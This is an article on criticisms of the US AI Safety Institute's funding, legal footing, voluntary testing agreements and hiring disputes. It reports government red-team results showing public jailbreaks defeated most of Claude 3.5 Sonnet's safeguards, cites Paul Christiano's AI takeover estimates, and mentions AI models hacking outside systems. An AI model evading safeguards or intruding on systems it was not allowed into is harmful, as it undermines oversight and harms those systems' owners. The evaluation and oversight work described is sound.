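# Criticisms of the US AI Safety Institute's mandate, capacity and independence

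## How the institute was set up, and the complaint that it lacked money, staff and a basis in law

The US AI Safety Institute was a small federal office that tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and wrote voluntary guidance on managing their risks. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. Between its launch in November 2023 and the change of administration in January 2025, some critics said it had too little money and too weak a legal basis for its work. Others objected that it could examine an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. It was also accused of serving a left-wing agenda and of being too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and part of which gives priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. Most of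 the people who complained about the institute's resources, unlike most of its other critics, wanted it to grow.

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988. It has no regulatory powers. Its roughly 3,400 employees maintain the country's units of measurement, keep official time and help industry agree on technical standards. NIST had worked for decades on speech recognition, machine learning and bias in facial recognition before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 made that work a national priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). In January 2023, NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

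On November 1, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would set up the institute through NIST. It was to help write standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, develop ways to identify AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could study emerging risks. Elizabeth Kelly, who had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI while working at the White House, became director on February 7, 2024. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by the autumn of 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

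### Whether the executive order created it

Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the announcement, and many people took the institute to be a product of it. Members of the House Science Committee did so in a December 2023 letter to NIST, in which they also complained about the agency's plans for research grants. However, *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that Commerce created the institute under powers it had long held, and that the institute then helped the department carry out the order.

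The text of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) supports the advocacy group's position. It does not name the institute. In section 4.1, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to complete several tasks. These included writing guidelines for developing AI safely and a generative AI companion to the risk framework, launching an initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, and setting procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. He did not specify who inside NIST should do the work. The order is explicit, however, where it calls for new bodies. Section 12 establishes a White House AI Council, and section 4.3 instructs the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish an AI Safety and Security Board.

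Commerce's own descriptions fit this reading. In November 2023 it said that the institute would "support the responsibilities" the order had given the department. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the department's release on Kelly's appointment, adds that the institute was set up "at the direction of President Biden". The president asked for the institute and the order gave it most of its early work, but it existed legally because of a decision inside the department. A later president could therefore revoke the order without closing the institute, and a later Commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress.

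### "An unfunded mandate"

The order provided no money. Section 13(b) made it "subject to the availability of appropriations", so any money had to come from Congress. Within weeks, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a group of experts that advises the president, wrote in *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute "must be sufficiently resourced" and would need full-time researchers, computing power and support staff. The committee warned against leaving sensitive work solely to volunteers from the consortium of companies, universities and non-profits that NIST was assembling to advise on AI safety. It also pointed to Britain, which had announced an initial £100 million for its own institute.

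In January 2024 a bipartisan group of senators asked the Senate Appropriations Committee to give the institute $10 million. As far as Rumman Chowdhury knew, none of the money had arrived when Kelly's appointment became public. Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team and now ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told VentureBeat that the institute was "an unfunded mandate via the executive order". She did not blame the White House much, because she thought a bill had little chance in such a polarised Congress.

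In March Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute, but NIST had to find the sum in money it already had. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a set of slides by the acting head of the agency's program coordination office, shows it as a "reprogramming" of the existing research budget, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million. The money therefore came from the rest of NIST's research, and Chowdhury's phrase remained strictly true. NIST did not use the full allowance at first. In May its director, Laurie Locascio, told a House hearing that the agency was spending $6 million on the institute, according to Nextgov's *NIST's emerging tech work will be 'very difficult' without sustained funding* (2024).

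Critics often compared the $10 million with Britain's £100 million. The comparison is rough, because the British figure was an opening investment and the American one a limit for a single fiscal year. Chowdhury estimated the British money at about $10 million a year, which would have made the two budgets about equal, but later figures suggest a much wider gap. Critics also compared the $10 million with the cost of training a leading model, which WIRED reported in December 2023 as $100 million or more. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so a tester does not need a developer's budget. But it has to hire from the same small pool of specialists and rent the same kind of computers, so having much less money would be a regular disadvantage.

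### The request for fiscal 2025

For the next year the administration asked for much more money, though published accounts disagree about how much. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, asked NIST to justify a "$50 million price tag" for the institute. *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, gives a figure of $65 million, which covers AI work across the whole Commerce Department.

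NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) requested an extra $47.7 million and 44 positions for all of the agency's AI work, including the institute, on top of an existing $35 million and 28 positions. In written answers to the committee, NIST (2024) then divided a round $50 million into $40.1 million for the institute and $9.9 million for work in its laboratories. The same answers give the increase as $41.7 million, but the budget submission's $47.7 million also appears in Szakal's slides and is the safer figure. Either way, the institute stood to receive about four times its 2024 ceiling.

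According to the submission, pay for the new staff would come to about $4.3 million in the first year, and $27.5 million, more than half of the increase, would go to outside grants and research contracts. NIST gave Congress one measure of success, the number of benchmarks it would evaluate on new AI testbeds. It expected to evaluate three in 2025 and 12 in 2029 with the increase, and none in any year without it.

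Congress never granted the increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee backed the request in full, but the House proposal would have given NIST as a whole $83.5 million less than it had sought, according to Robusto's memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*. More than 90 groups, including OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union, had supported the request. In March 2025 lawmakers extended the 2024 arrangement to the end of September, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2025).

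Meanwhile, a national security memorandum of October 2024 expanded the institute's duties. It made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing and told it to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024), published two weeks later by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, noted that the United States had announced less money for its institute than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore.

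### Staff and laboratories

Much of the evidence people cited to show that the institute lacked money is about NIST as a whole. Locascio told the House in May 2024 that the year's cuts had forced the agency to freeze hiring, take fewer students and postdoctoral researchers and cut back some programs, as Taylor (2024) reported for the American Institute of Physics. But the students and postdocs whom NIST let go had been working on electric vehicles and on clinical and biological standards, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). In written answers to the committee, NIST explained that it had looked for savings in money it had not yet committed, while trying to protect the fields that Congress had marked as priorities, including emerging technologies. A university centre for forensic statistics lost its last $3.8 million, and the cybersecurity staff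 cut back work on government identity cards to clear a backlog in the national database of software flaws.

The institute did hire during this period. Most of its staff were still in their first, probationary year in February 2025, so they must have joined within the previous year, and the Department of Commerce said after one year that it had "established, staffed and stood up" the office. The institute offered government pay, and the computer scientists in the 2025 request would have earned between about $99,000 and $164,000. A Government Accountability Office report of February 2023 had already listed uncompetitive pay among the reasons NIST struggled to attract technical specialists. This problem affected the institute directly, perhaps more than any other part of the agency, because few employers pay so much more than the government as AI companies do.

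Robusto writes that NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10 per cent in fiscal 2024, a figure that often appears in this debate. Szakal's slides confirm it, showing a fall from $1,627 million to $1,460 million. But more than half of that fall was in money that Congress sends through NIST to local projects. Research funding fell by a little under 4 per cent, and funding for buildings fell by about a third, from $130 million to $88 million.

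NIST's buildings were already in poor condition. A 2023 study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, summarised in Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says*, found that about 63 per cent of the research buildings on NIST's two campuses, in Maryland and Colorado, fell short of the Commerce Department's standards. Leaks had destroyed an electron microscope, power cuts had wiped out data, and scientists had built their own climate controls from hardware-store humidifiers. Technical staff spent so much time on such repairs that their productivity fell by 10 to 40 per cent. The study estimated that it would cost $834 million just to return the buildings to their original condition.

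This evidence is damning for NIST but has much less to do with the AI Safety Institute. The damage was to precision measurement, where a swing in temperature or a stray magnetic field can spoil weeks of work. Neither disrupts software testing as long as the power and the network hold. The link is indirect, through the agency budget that repairs, laboratories and the institute all shared. Robusto warned that continued underfunding would make NIST choose between the safety of its employees and its core research.

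Locascio told the House in reply that NIST was on track to meet every deadline in the executive order, but that without additional funding for the institute the coming years would be "very, very tough". When Lucas asked why the institute had taken until May 21, 2024 to publish a statement of its vision, the agency did not cite a lack of money, but answered that the director had arrived only in February and needed the time to build a team and consult outsiders. Kelly said on her appointment that she would carry out the order's tasks first and then build the institute into "a long-term asset for the country and the world".

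### An office without a statute

The institute's chance of becoming a long-term asset depended on law as well as money. Congress supports a federal office through two separate acts, an authorization, which gives the office a basis in statute and defines its purpose, and an appropriation, which funds it. By the end of 2024 the institute had a small appropriation but no authorization. The Center for AI Policy warned that because an administrative change had created the institute, its scope could shift, or the office could disappear, "through simple department-level action". This was a real possibility, because Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election, had promised to repeal the executive order that gave the institute its purpose.

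Chowdhury had been less worried about politics. She was glad that the institute was part of NIST, whose staff she called "the adults in the room", and she argued that career civil servants were not "at the whims of whoever is in power". Civil servants may well ignore the party in power when they measure something, but they have no say in whether the department keeps their unit open.

The obvious remedy was an authorization bill. More than 45 companies, universities and non-profits supported one, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, and legislators from both parties sponsored versions. Congress ended its session without passing any of them, after a quarrel in the Senate over the institute's alleged politics. Authorization would have stopped a Commerce secretary from abolishing the institute by memo, but Congress could still have left it without funds.

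Another proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate*, urged Congress to charter an independent charity that could raise private funds for NIST. Its model was the foundation that has supported the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention since the 1990s and has raised $2.2 billion for some 1,400 health programs. A NIST foundation could pay fellows closer to market salaries, run prize competitions, and finance quick evaluations of new models without waiting for federal procurement.

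The federation acknowledged that foundations of this kind have been accused of letting donors steer the research. The National Football League allegedly tried to influence who would study brain injuries with its money, and Coca-Cola gave to the disease-control foundation for work on obesity and diet. The proposed safeguards would give donors no say over projects, require them to declare their interests and bar them from remaining anonymous. These rules are sensible, but they would be unusually hard to uphold for an AI safety office. The most likely donors are AI companies and the philanthropies that already finance AI safety research, and critics suspected the institute of being too close to both. A foundation would have eased the institute's shortage of money but strengthened those critics' case. It also needed an act of Congress, so it would have faced the same obstacle that had stopped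 the authorization bill.

### What happened after January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, and the institute survived, which confirms that its existence did not depend on the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation explained that week that staff could continue their work until the president told the Commerce Department to change course. The group expected at least a new name, and the department renamed the institute in June 2025. The warning about weak legal foundations was half right, since the executive branch did not close the institute but could remake it without a vote in Congress.

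The institute's staff faced a more immediate threat. On February 19, 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at NIST, mainly probationary employees. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, explained that this might be fatal to the institute, which was so new that most of its employees were still on probation. The planned 500 dismissals covered all of NIST, however, so the figure does not show how many people the institute lost. Kelly had announced her departure two weeks earlier, saying that no other group in the government could match her staff's technical skill. Locascio had left at the start of the year. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing and called for a "light-touch" approach built on standards.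 An authorizing statute would have done little to protect the probationary staff, who were vulnerable because they had been hired recently.

Later reporting supports the critics' complaint about money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8, 2026, gives the office's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. That is the same as the 2024 ceiling, although the models the office examines have become far more capable in the more than two years since. By August, OpenAI, whose products the office tests, had joined those asking policymakers to increase the office's funding. The same report describes unstable leadership. A new director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials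 told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Some observers hoped that this closer tie might bring the office more money.

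## Voluntary agreements with developers and the complaint of weak leverage

The institute had no right to see developers' models, and neither a larger budget nor a statute would by itself have given it one. At first it had only a promise from leading AI companies to let the government test their newest models before release. The companies had made this promise in 2023 as one of their voluntary commitments to the White House, as Reich (2025) recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, was a senior adviser at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025. The institute turned the promise into its first formal agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024.

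### How the agreements worked

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the memorandum of understanding that each company signed with the institute. The institute would receive "major new models" before and after their public release, join the company in researching how to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. According to Reich, the agreements were detailed and governed how staff would access a model and when they could share their findings. NIST's announcement included none of those details, and it mentioned no minimum testing time or penalty for a company that withdrew or disregarded advice.

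The American and British institutes tested each model side by side, using their own tests. Staff first ran trial versions, checked the results for faults that might make the model look weaker than it was, and corrected them before running the full set. They gave the developer their initial findings before it released the model, but NIST published the results for Anthropic's model four weeks after its release and those for OpenAI's model 13 days after. The British institute did not publish its biology findings on either model.

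### The tests of late 2024

The testers first evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looking at four areas: biology, cyberattack skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the model solved 32.5 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 35 per cent. It fell well short of human experts on most multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology, although with specialised software it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It did worst on safeguards. The US staff tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked.

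OpenAI's o1 followed in December. This time the testers covered biology, cyberattack skills and software, but not safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and three other federal bodies with helping the US staff. The model solved 45 per cent of the hacking challenges, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. On one group of British hacking tasks, the published summary gives o1 a score of 36 per cent and the technical report gives 46 per cent. The discrepancy is probably a clerical slip, but the lower score would put o1 well behind the best older model and the higher score would put it level.

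NIST describes the time allowed for testing only as "a limited period". Anthropic released its model less than eight weeks after signing the agreement, so the testers probably had no longer than that. In their technical report on Sonnet, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) expected ordinary users to get around the safeguards in ways the testers had missed. The institutes wanted more time, more resources and a chance to watch the model in use. They had also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the model might have done better with a larger budget.

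Testing o1 was also harder because OpenAI had given the testers an early version, which often failed to use software tools properly and lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. The staff built workarounds, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better adapted to using tools might score higher. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

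Both technical reports carry a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. The disclaimer was scientifically honest, since the tests were short and narrow, but it also meant that the institute never issued a verdict that a company could have defied.

### If a developer refused

If a developer had refused to hand over a new model in late 2024, the institute could have asked again, appealed to the White House or told the public. It could not have ordered the company to cooperate, because NIST has no regulatory powers.

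The institute could still have tested the model after release, as any customer could. This was easiest when the developer let anyone download the model. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, as practice in joint testing. They used three standard benchmarks, and NIST acknowledged that two were probably too easy to show differences between good models. If the testers had found something dangerous, Meta could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

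A company could also sign an agreement and then allow only a few days of testing, or supply an unfinished version of its model. The institute could describe such limits in its published report, as it did with o1, but it could not require more access. It might also have found it harder to publicly shame a partner than a company that had never signed, because the agreements governed what the institute could share.

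The institute also could not act if a company ignored its findings. Anthropic received the initial findings on Sonnet before releasing the model. NIST did not report asking for a delay, and it noted that other companies' safeguards had the same weakness. If the institute had asked for one, Anthropic could have refused without being fined or losing a licence. Kelly, the institute's director, pointed out that other regulators could already act when a bank or employer used AI to decide on loans or jobs. But those powers covered particular uses of AI and would not have let the institute hold back a model.

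### The one compulsory rule

Executive Order 14110 did impose one duty on developers, but they owed it to the Commerce Department, not the institute. A company that used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model had to tell the government about the model and report the results of its safety tests. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, a July 2024 interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, Kelly said that most models then on the market had used up to about a tenth of that amount. Biden had based the rule on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was in charge of the rule and had not yet finished the detailed regulations.

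The rule would have given the government information about a model, but no right to test it. The government would have kept the companies' reports confidential. The reporting duty ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

Even if the threshold had survived, it would have missed much of what the institute wanted to examine. Kelly told CSIS that her staff looked for big gains in ability, whatever a model's size, because smaller and more efficient models were doing surprisingly well. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) supports her view, reporting that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. But the order allowed the Commerce Secretary to update the threshold, so a later administration could have lowered it.

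### The case against relying on consent

Critics have made their fullest case against this system since 2025, as the institute's successor has continued to depend on developers' consent. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complained that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on tests by the companies themselves or by firms they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because the government also runs tests. But its testers need the company's permission too, and in 2024 they looked at only a few kinds of risk.

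The system also left out companies that had not signed. Kelly told CSIS in July 2024 that all the leading developers had committed to working with the institute on tests. Only two signed agreements that summer, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not follow until May 2026. The companies most willing to sign may be those that expect to do well in the tests, in which case voluntary testing would miss the models that most need it.

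A tester that relies on invitations also has a reason to soften its criticism. The Sonnet results count against this suspicion, since NIST stated plainly that most of the jailbreaks had worked. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted stronger oversight, saw "significant shortcomings" in the model's safeguards and in its biology results, and treated the findings as proof of the institute's value. However, NIST qualified the message somewhat by adding that definitions of a harmful request are "often subjective". Two published tests are too few to show whether the institute holds back criticism, and outsiders cannot know what testers might have left out.

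Companies could also influence the institute's guidance through its consortium, which had about 280 members by mid-2024, including AI developers, banks and health-care firms. Members paid $1,000 a year and joined task forces on subjects such as biosecurity and safeguards. SC Media reported that OpenAI and Anthropic joined in February 2024, so both were helping to develop testing guidelines before they agreed to have their own models tested. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, spoke of regulatory capture, in which public rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain.

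The fee can hardly have bought much influence. Even if every member paid, it would have raised about $280,000 a year, less than 3 per cent of the institute's $10 million ceiling. Companies could gain more influence through their expertise, because they knew more than anyone else about how the newest models worked and could afford to send staff to meetings. SC Media noted that Anthropic had publicly called for another $15 million for NIST in 2023. A company may ask Congress to fund its own examiner simply because it wants a competent one, but the arrangement is still awkward.

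### What the institute's defenders replied

Kelly did not regard the lack of regulatory power as a defect. She told CSIS that her staff had to be nimble because the technology was so new and changed so quickly, which was "why we're not a regulatory organization". She also thought companies had good reason to cooperate, because a serious accident would set back the whole industry. In return, the government could offer them knowledge they lacked, from its specialists in cyberattacks and biological weapons. The o1 test, which the NSA helped with, fits that argument.

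Kelly also expected the institute's guidance to have some indirect influence. Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, imagined a bank's chief technology officer reading it and asking an AI supplier to prove that it followed the recommended practices. Kelly agreed and noted that the federal government was a potential customer too. In an interview reported in Washington AI Network's *U.S. AI Safety Institute’s Elizabeth Kelly on U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation*, she argued that companies that published more about their models would help create an "ecosystem of trust". Customer pressure may influence a company that sells to banks, but it is less likely to affect one that gives its model away.

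Reich believed that the White House had found the original commitments easy to negotiate because they served the companies' interests. Outside testing let a company credibly claim that it was not just evaluating itself, and might give it some protection against legal liability if a disaster followed. As far as he knew, no company had abandoned its commitments by January 17, 2025, his last day at the institute.

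This explains why developers signed, and it fairly answers anyone who expected them to withdraw immediately. It does not show that they would have accepted advice that hurt their business, because none had yet faced a public demand to delay a valuable product. Reich worried that people would mistake the institute for a safety certifier. Companies would then have benefited from a government endorsement that the institute had deliberately avoided giving.

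### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The institute's successor, CAISI, gained more access but no power to compel it. It announced the three new agreements in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* on May 5, 2026. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that CAISI had by then renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may now supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. This is a real improvement because testers can measure what a model can do without first having to defeat its refusals, but developers still decide whether to provide such a version.

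Later that month Trump postponed signing an order on AI testing because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argued that voluntary testing had become "the ceiling" of the administration's policy. It warned that without even a voluntary framework, officials would get access through back channels, on terms that varied from case to case.

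On June 2, Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs several agencies, including Commerce through NIST, to create a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press, although some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI".

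On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a broader accord. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check them and form a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Meta signed it, though it was not among the five companies whose testing agreements NIST had announced by May. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" after AI models had recently hacked into outside systems. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead. The accord left open the possibility of turning its steps into law, but by early November the administration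 had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News.

Outsiders meanwhile learned less about the government's own testing. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of leading models. ABC News confirmed in November that the reports had stopped and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration also refused to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. Publicity was one of the few kinds of pressure the institute could put on a developer, and its successor has largely lost it, although secrecy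 can be justified for details that would help an attacker.

The office still publishes guidance on testing. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until February 22 on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using a model. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Such guidance may improve other people's tests, but the public cannot learn from it how a particular model performed.

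States have meanwhile imposed legal duties on developers, which the institute could not do. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers face legal consequences for breaking these rules, though they faced none for turning the institute away. But none of these laws requires a company to give government testers an unreleased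 model, so the federal office still needs the company's consent to test one.

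## Research grants, appointments and ties to effective altruism

NIST did not have enough specialists to do all of the institute's research, so it planned to pay outside groups for some of it. The plan led to a dispute with Congress about six weeks after the institute's launch. Another dispute, in March 2024, was over a researcher the institute was about to hire. Critics cited ties to effective altruism in both disputes, but some of their strongest complaints were unrelated to the movement.

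### The House committee's letter

On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, led the group.

Leaders of the House Science Committee objected to how NIST planned to award grants for the institute. Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for committee chair Frank Lucas, described the events in Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023). She said NIST officials told committee staff on November 2, the day after the Commerce Department announced the institute, that they planned to fund two outside groups. According to Vaughan, the officials gave no sign of a competition or a public notice, and they did not mention the plan at a public listening session on November 17 or a briefing for congressional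 staff on December 11.

The lawmakers also doubted the quality of the research NIST would fund. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not improved through expert criticism, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* (2023). Researchers disagreed even about the field's scope and definitions. The lawmakers thought designing sound new tests could take years and "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right". They wanted NIST to hold grant recipients to the same standards as other federally funded scientists and asked for a briefing on how it would spend the money, as Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* reported.

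They did not mention effective altruism. They named the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its research for the US government, only in a footnote that cited its recent report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

People with quite different worries about AI also shared the complaint about rigour. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, cited the letter in February 2024 when NIST asked the public for comments. In *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), it agreed that the field's tools and methods lacked scientific validity and urged NIST to build consensus on empirically sound methods that protected people's rights.

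### The planned grant to RAND

Politico connected the letter to effective altruism. An AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company told Politico anonymously that RAND was one of the two groups NIST meant to fund. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny this, and would not name the other group. RAND did not answer questions about a partnership.

Earlier in 2023 RAND had received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, which funds many effective altruist causes with the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Politico counted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, among the movement's adherents. It also reported that senior RAND staff had contributed heavily to Executive Order 14110, so NIST would have been paying RAND to help with tasks that RAND staff had helped to write. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology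 and Security Policy Center* describes a further gift of $6 million to be spent at Matheny's discretion, made after one in July 2024.

NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". Its spokesperson would not say whether officials had discussed RAND with committee staff on November 2. AIPressRoom's *America's Big AI Safety Plan Faces a Budget Crunch*, a reprint of a WIRED article, quotes another statement, in which NIST said only that it would answer the letter "through the appropriate channels". If Vaughan's account was accurate, NIST had changed its plans, because in November it had apparently not intended to hold a competition.

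No grant from the institute to RAND has become public. In September 2024 NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a research centre on evaluating AI. NIST (2024) explained that it awarded the money through an existing grant programme and that the centre supports its AI Innovation Lab, a separate part of the agency's AI work. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the centre studies privacy, fairness and explainability as well as safety.

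The letter may have stopped the RAND grant, but a lack of money could also have stopped it, because Congress never approved the funding increase that NIST had hoped would pay for most of the institute's outside research.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign because the institute was expected to hire Paul Christiano. Christiano, a computer scientist, had ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future deserve great weight now. The employees reportedly feared that his beliefs would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said officials had rushed him through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. VentureBeat was also told that the decision had come directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

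The evidence for a staff revolt was thin. VentureBeat relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether any of them worked at NIST or how many employees had threatened to leave. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not commented when the story appeared. No resignation over the appointment has become public since. Some NIST scientists may well have been unhappy, but VentureBeat did not report enough evidence to justify calling the situation a "crisis".

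Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety in April. His job was to design and run tests of advanced models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security. He had a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, which worked on making models behave as people intend. There he helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, a now-standard method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He had also founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, where he started a project to test companies' models from outside. It became METR, now one of the best-known independent evaluators.

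Raimondo defended her choices, saying she had picked the best people in their fields. The claim was easy to support for this job, since very few people had experience testing advanced models for dangerous abilities.

Coverage of the appointment often introduced Christiano as someone who saw a 50 per cent chance of AI "doom". On the podcast *Bankless* in 2023, he had put the chance of doom soon after AI reached human level at roughly even, but "doom" covered more than extinction. In *My views on "doom"*, a post he wrote that April, Christiano (2023) gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that most people would die within those ten years at 20 per cent. He warned readers against treating any of these numbers as precise. The 50 per cent figure is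 more than double his estimate of the chance of mass death.

### Conflict of interest, choice of risks and fair process

Critics of the RAND grant and of Christiano's appointment conflated three objections that require different kinds of evidence. They suspected a conflict of interest, expected the institute to study the wrong risks, and thought officials had made their choices unfairly.

To show a conflict of interest, a critic would have to identify something that RAND or Christiano stood to gain from the institute's decisions. Some researchers told Politico that effective altruism's ties to leading AI companies suggested an effort to hold back those companies' competitors. Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND's work does not show that any company would have benefited from a NIST grant.

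A more concrete tie is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic, Matheny and Christiano were among the first trustees. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, when he joined the institute. Trustees had no financial stake in Anthropic, but within months Christiano went from helping to oversee the company to running the tests of its models. This was a fair reason for concern, and leaving the trust only partly removed it. However, NIST reported frankly on the weak safeguards of Anthropic's model, and its report gives no sign of favouritism.

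The objection about risks is harder to judge. Critics argued that effective altruists cared so much about a future catastrophe that they neglected harms people could already measure, such as bias and misinformation. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an anonymous AI and biosecurity researcher complained that Washington had "skipped entirely over" research into whether the risk existed. To show that Christiano caused such neglect at the institute, a critic would need evidence that its priorities changed because of him.

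The two tests of unreleased models that the institute published in 2024 fit the critics' description, since neither measured bias or misinformation. But Biden had asked for work on dangerous capabilities in the executive order, months before Christiano arrived, and any competent head of testing would probably have started with them. The hacking scores that NIST published were also modest and hardly alarmist. Christiano was only one of seven leaders the department had named by April, including the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, a longtime NIST scientist.

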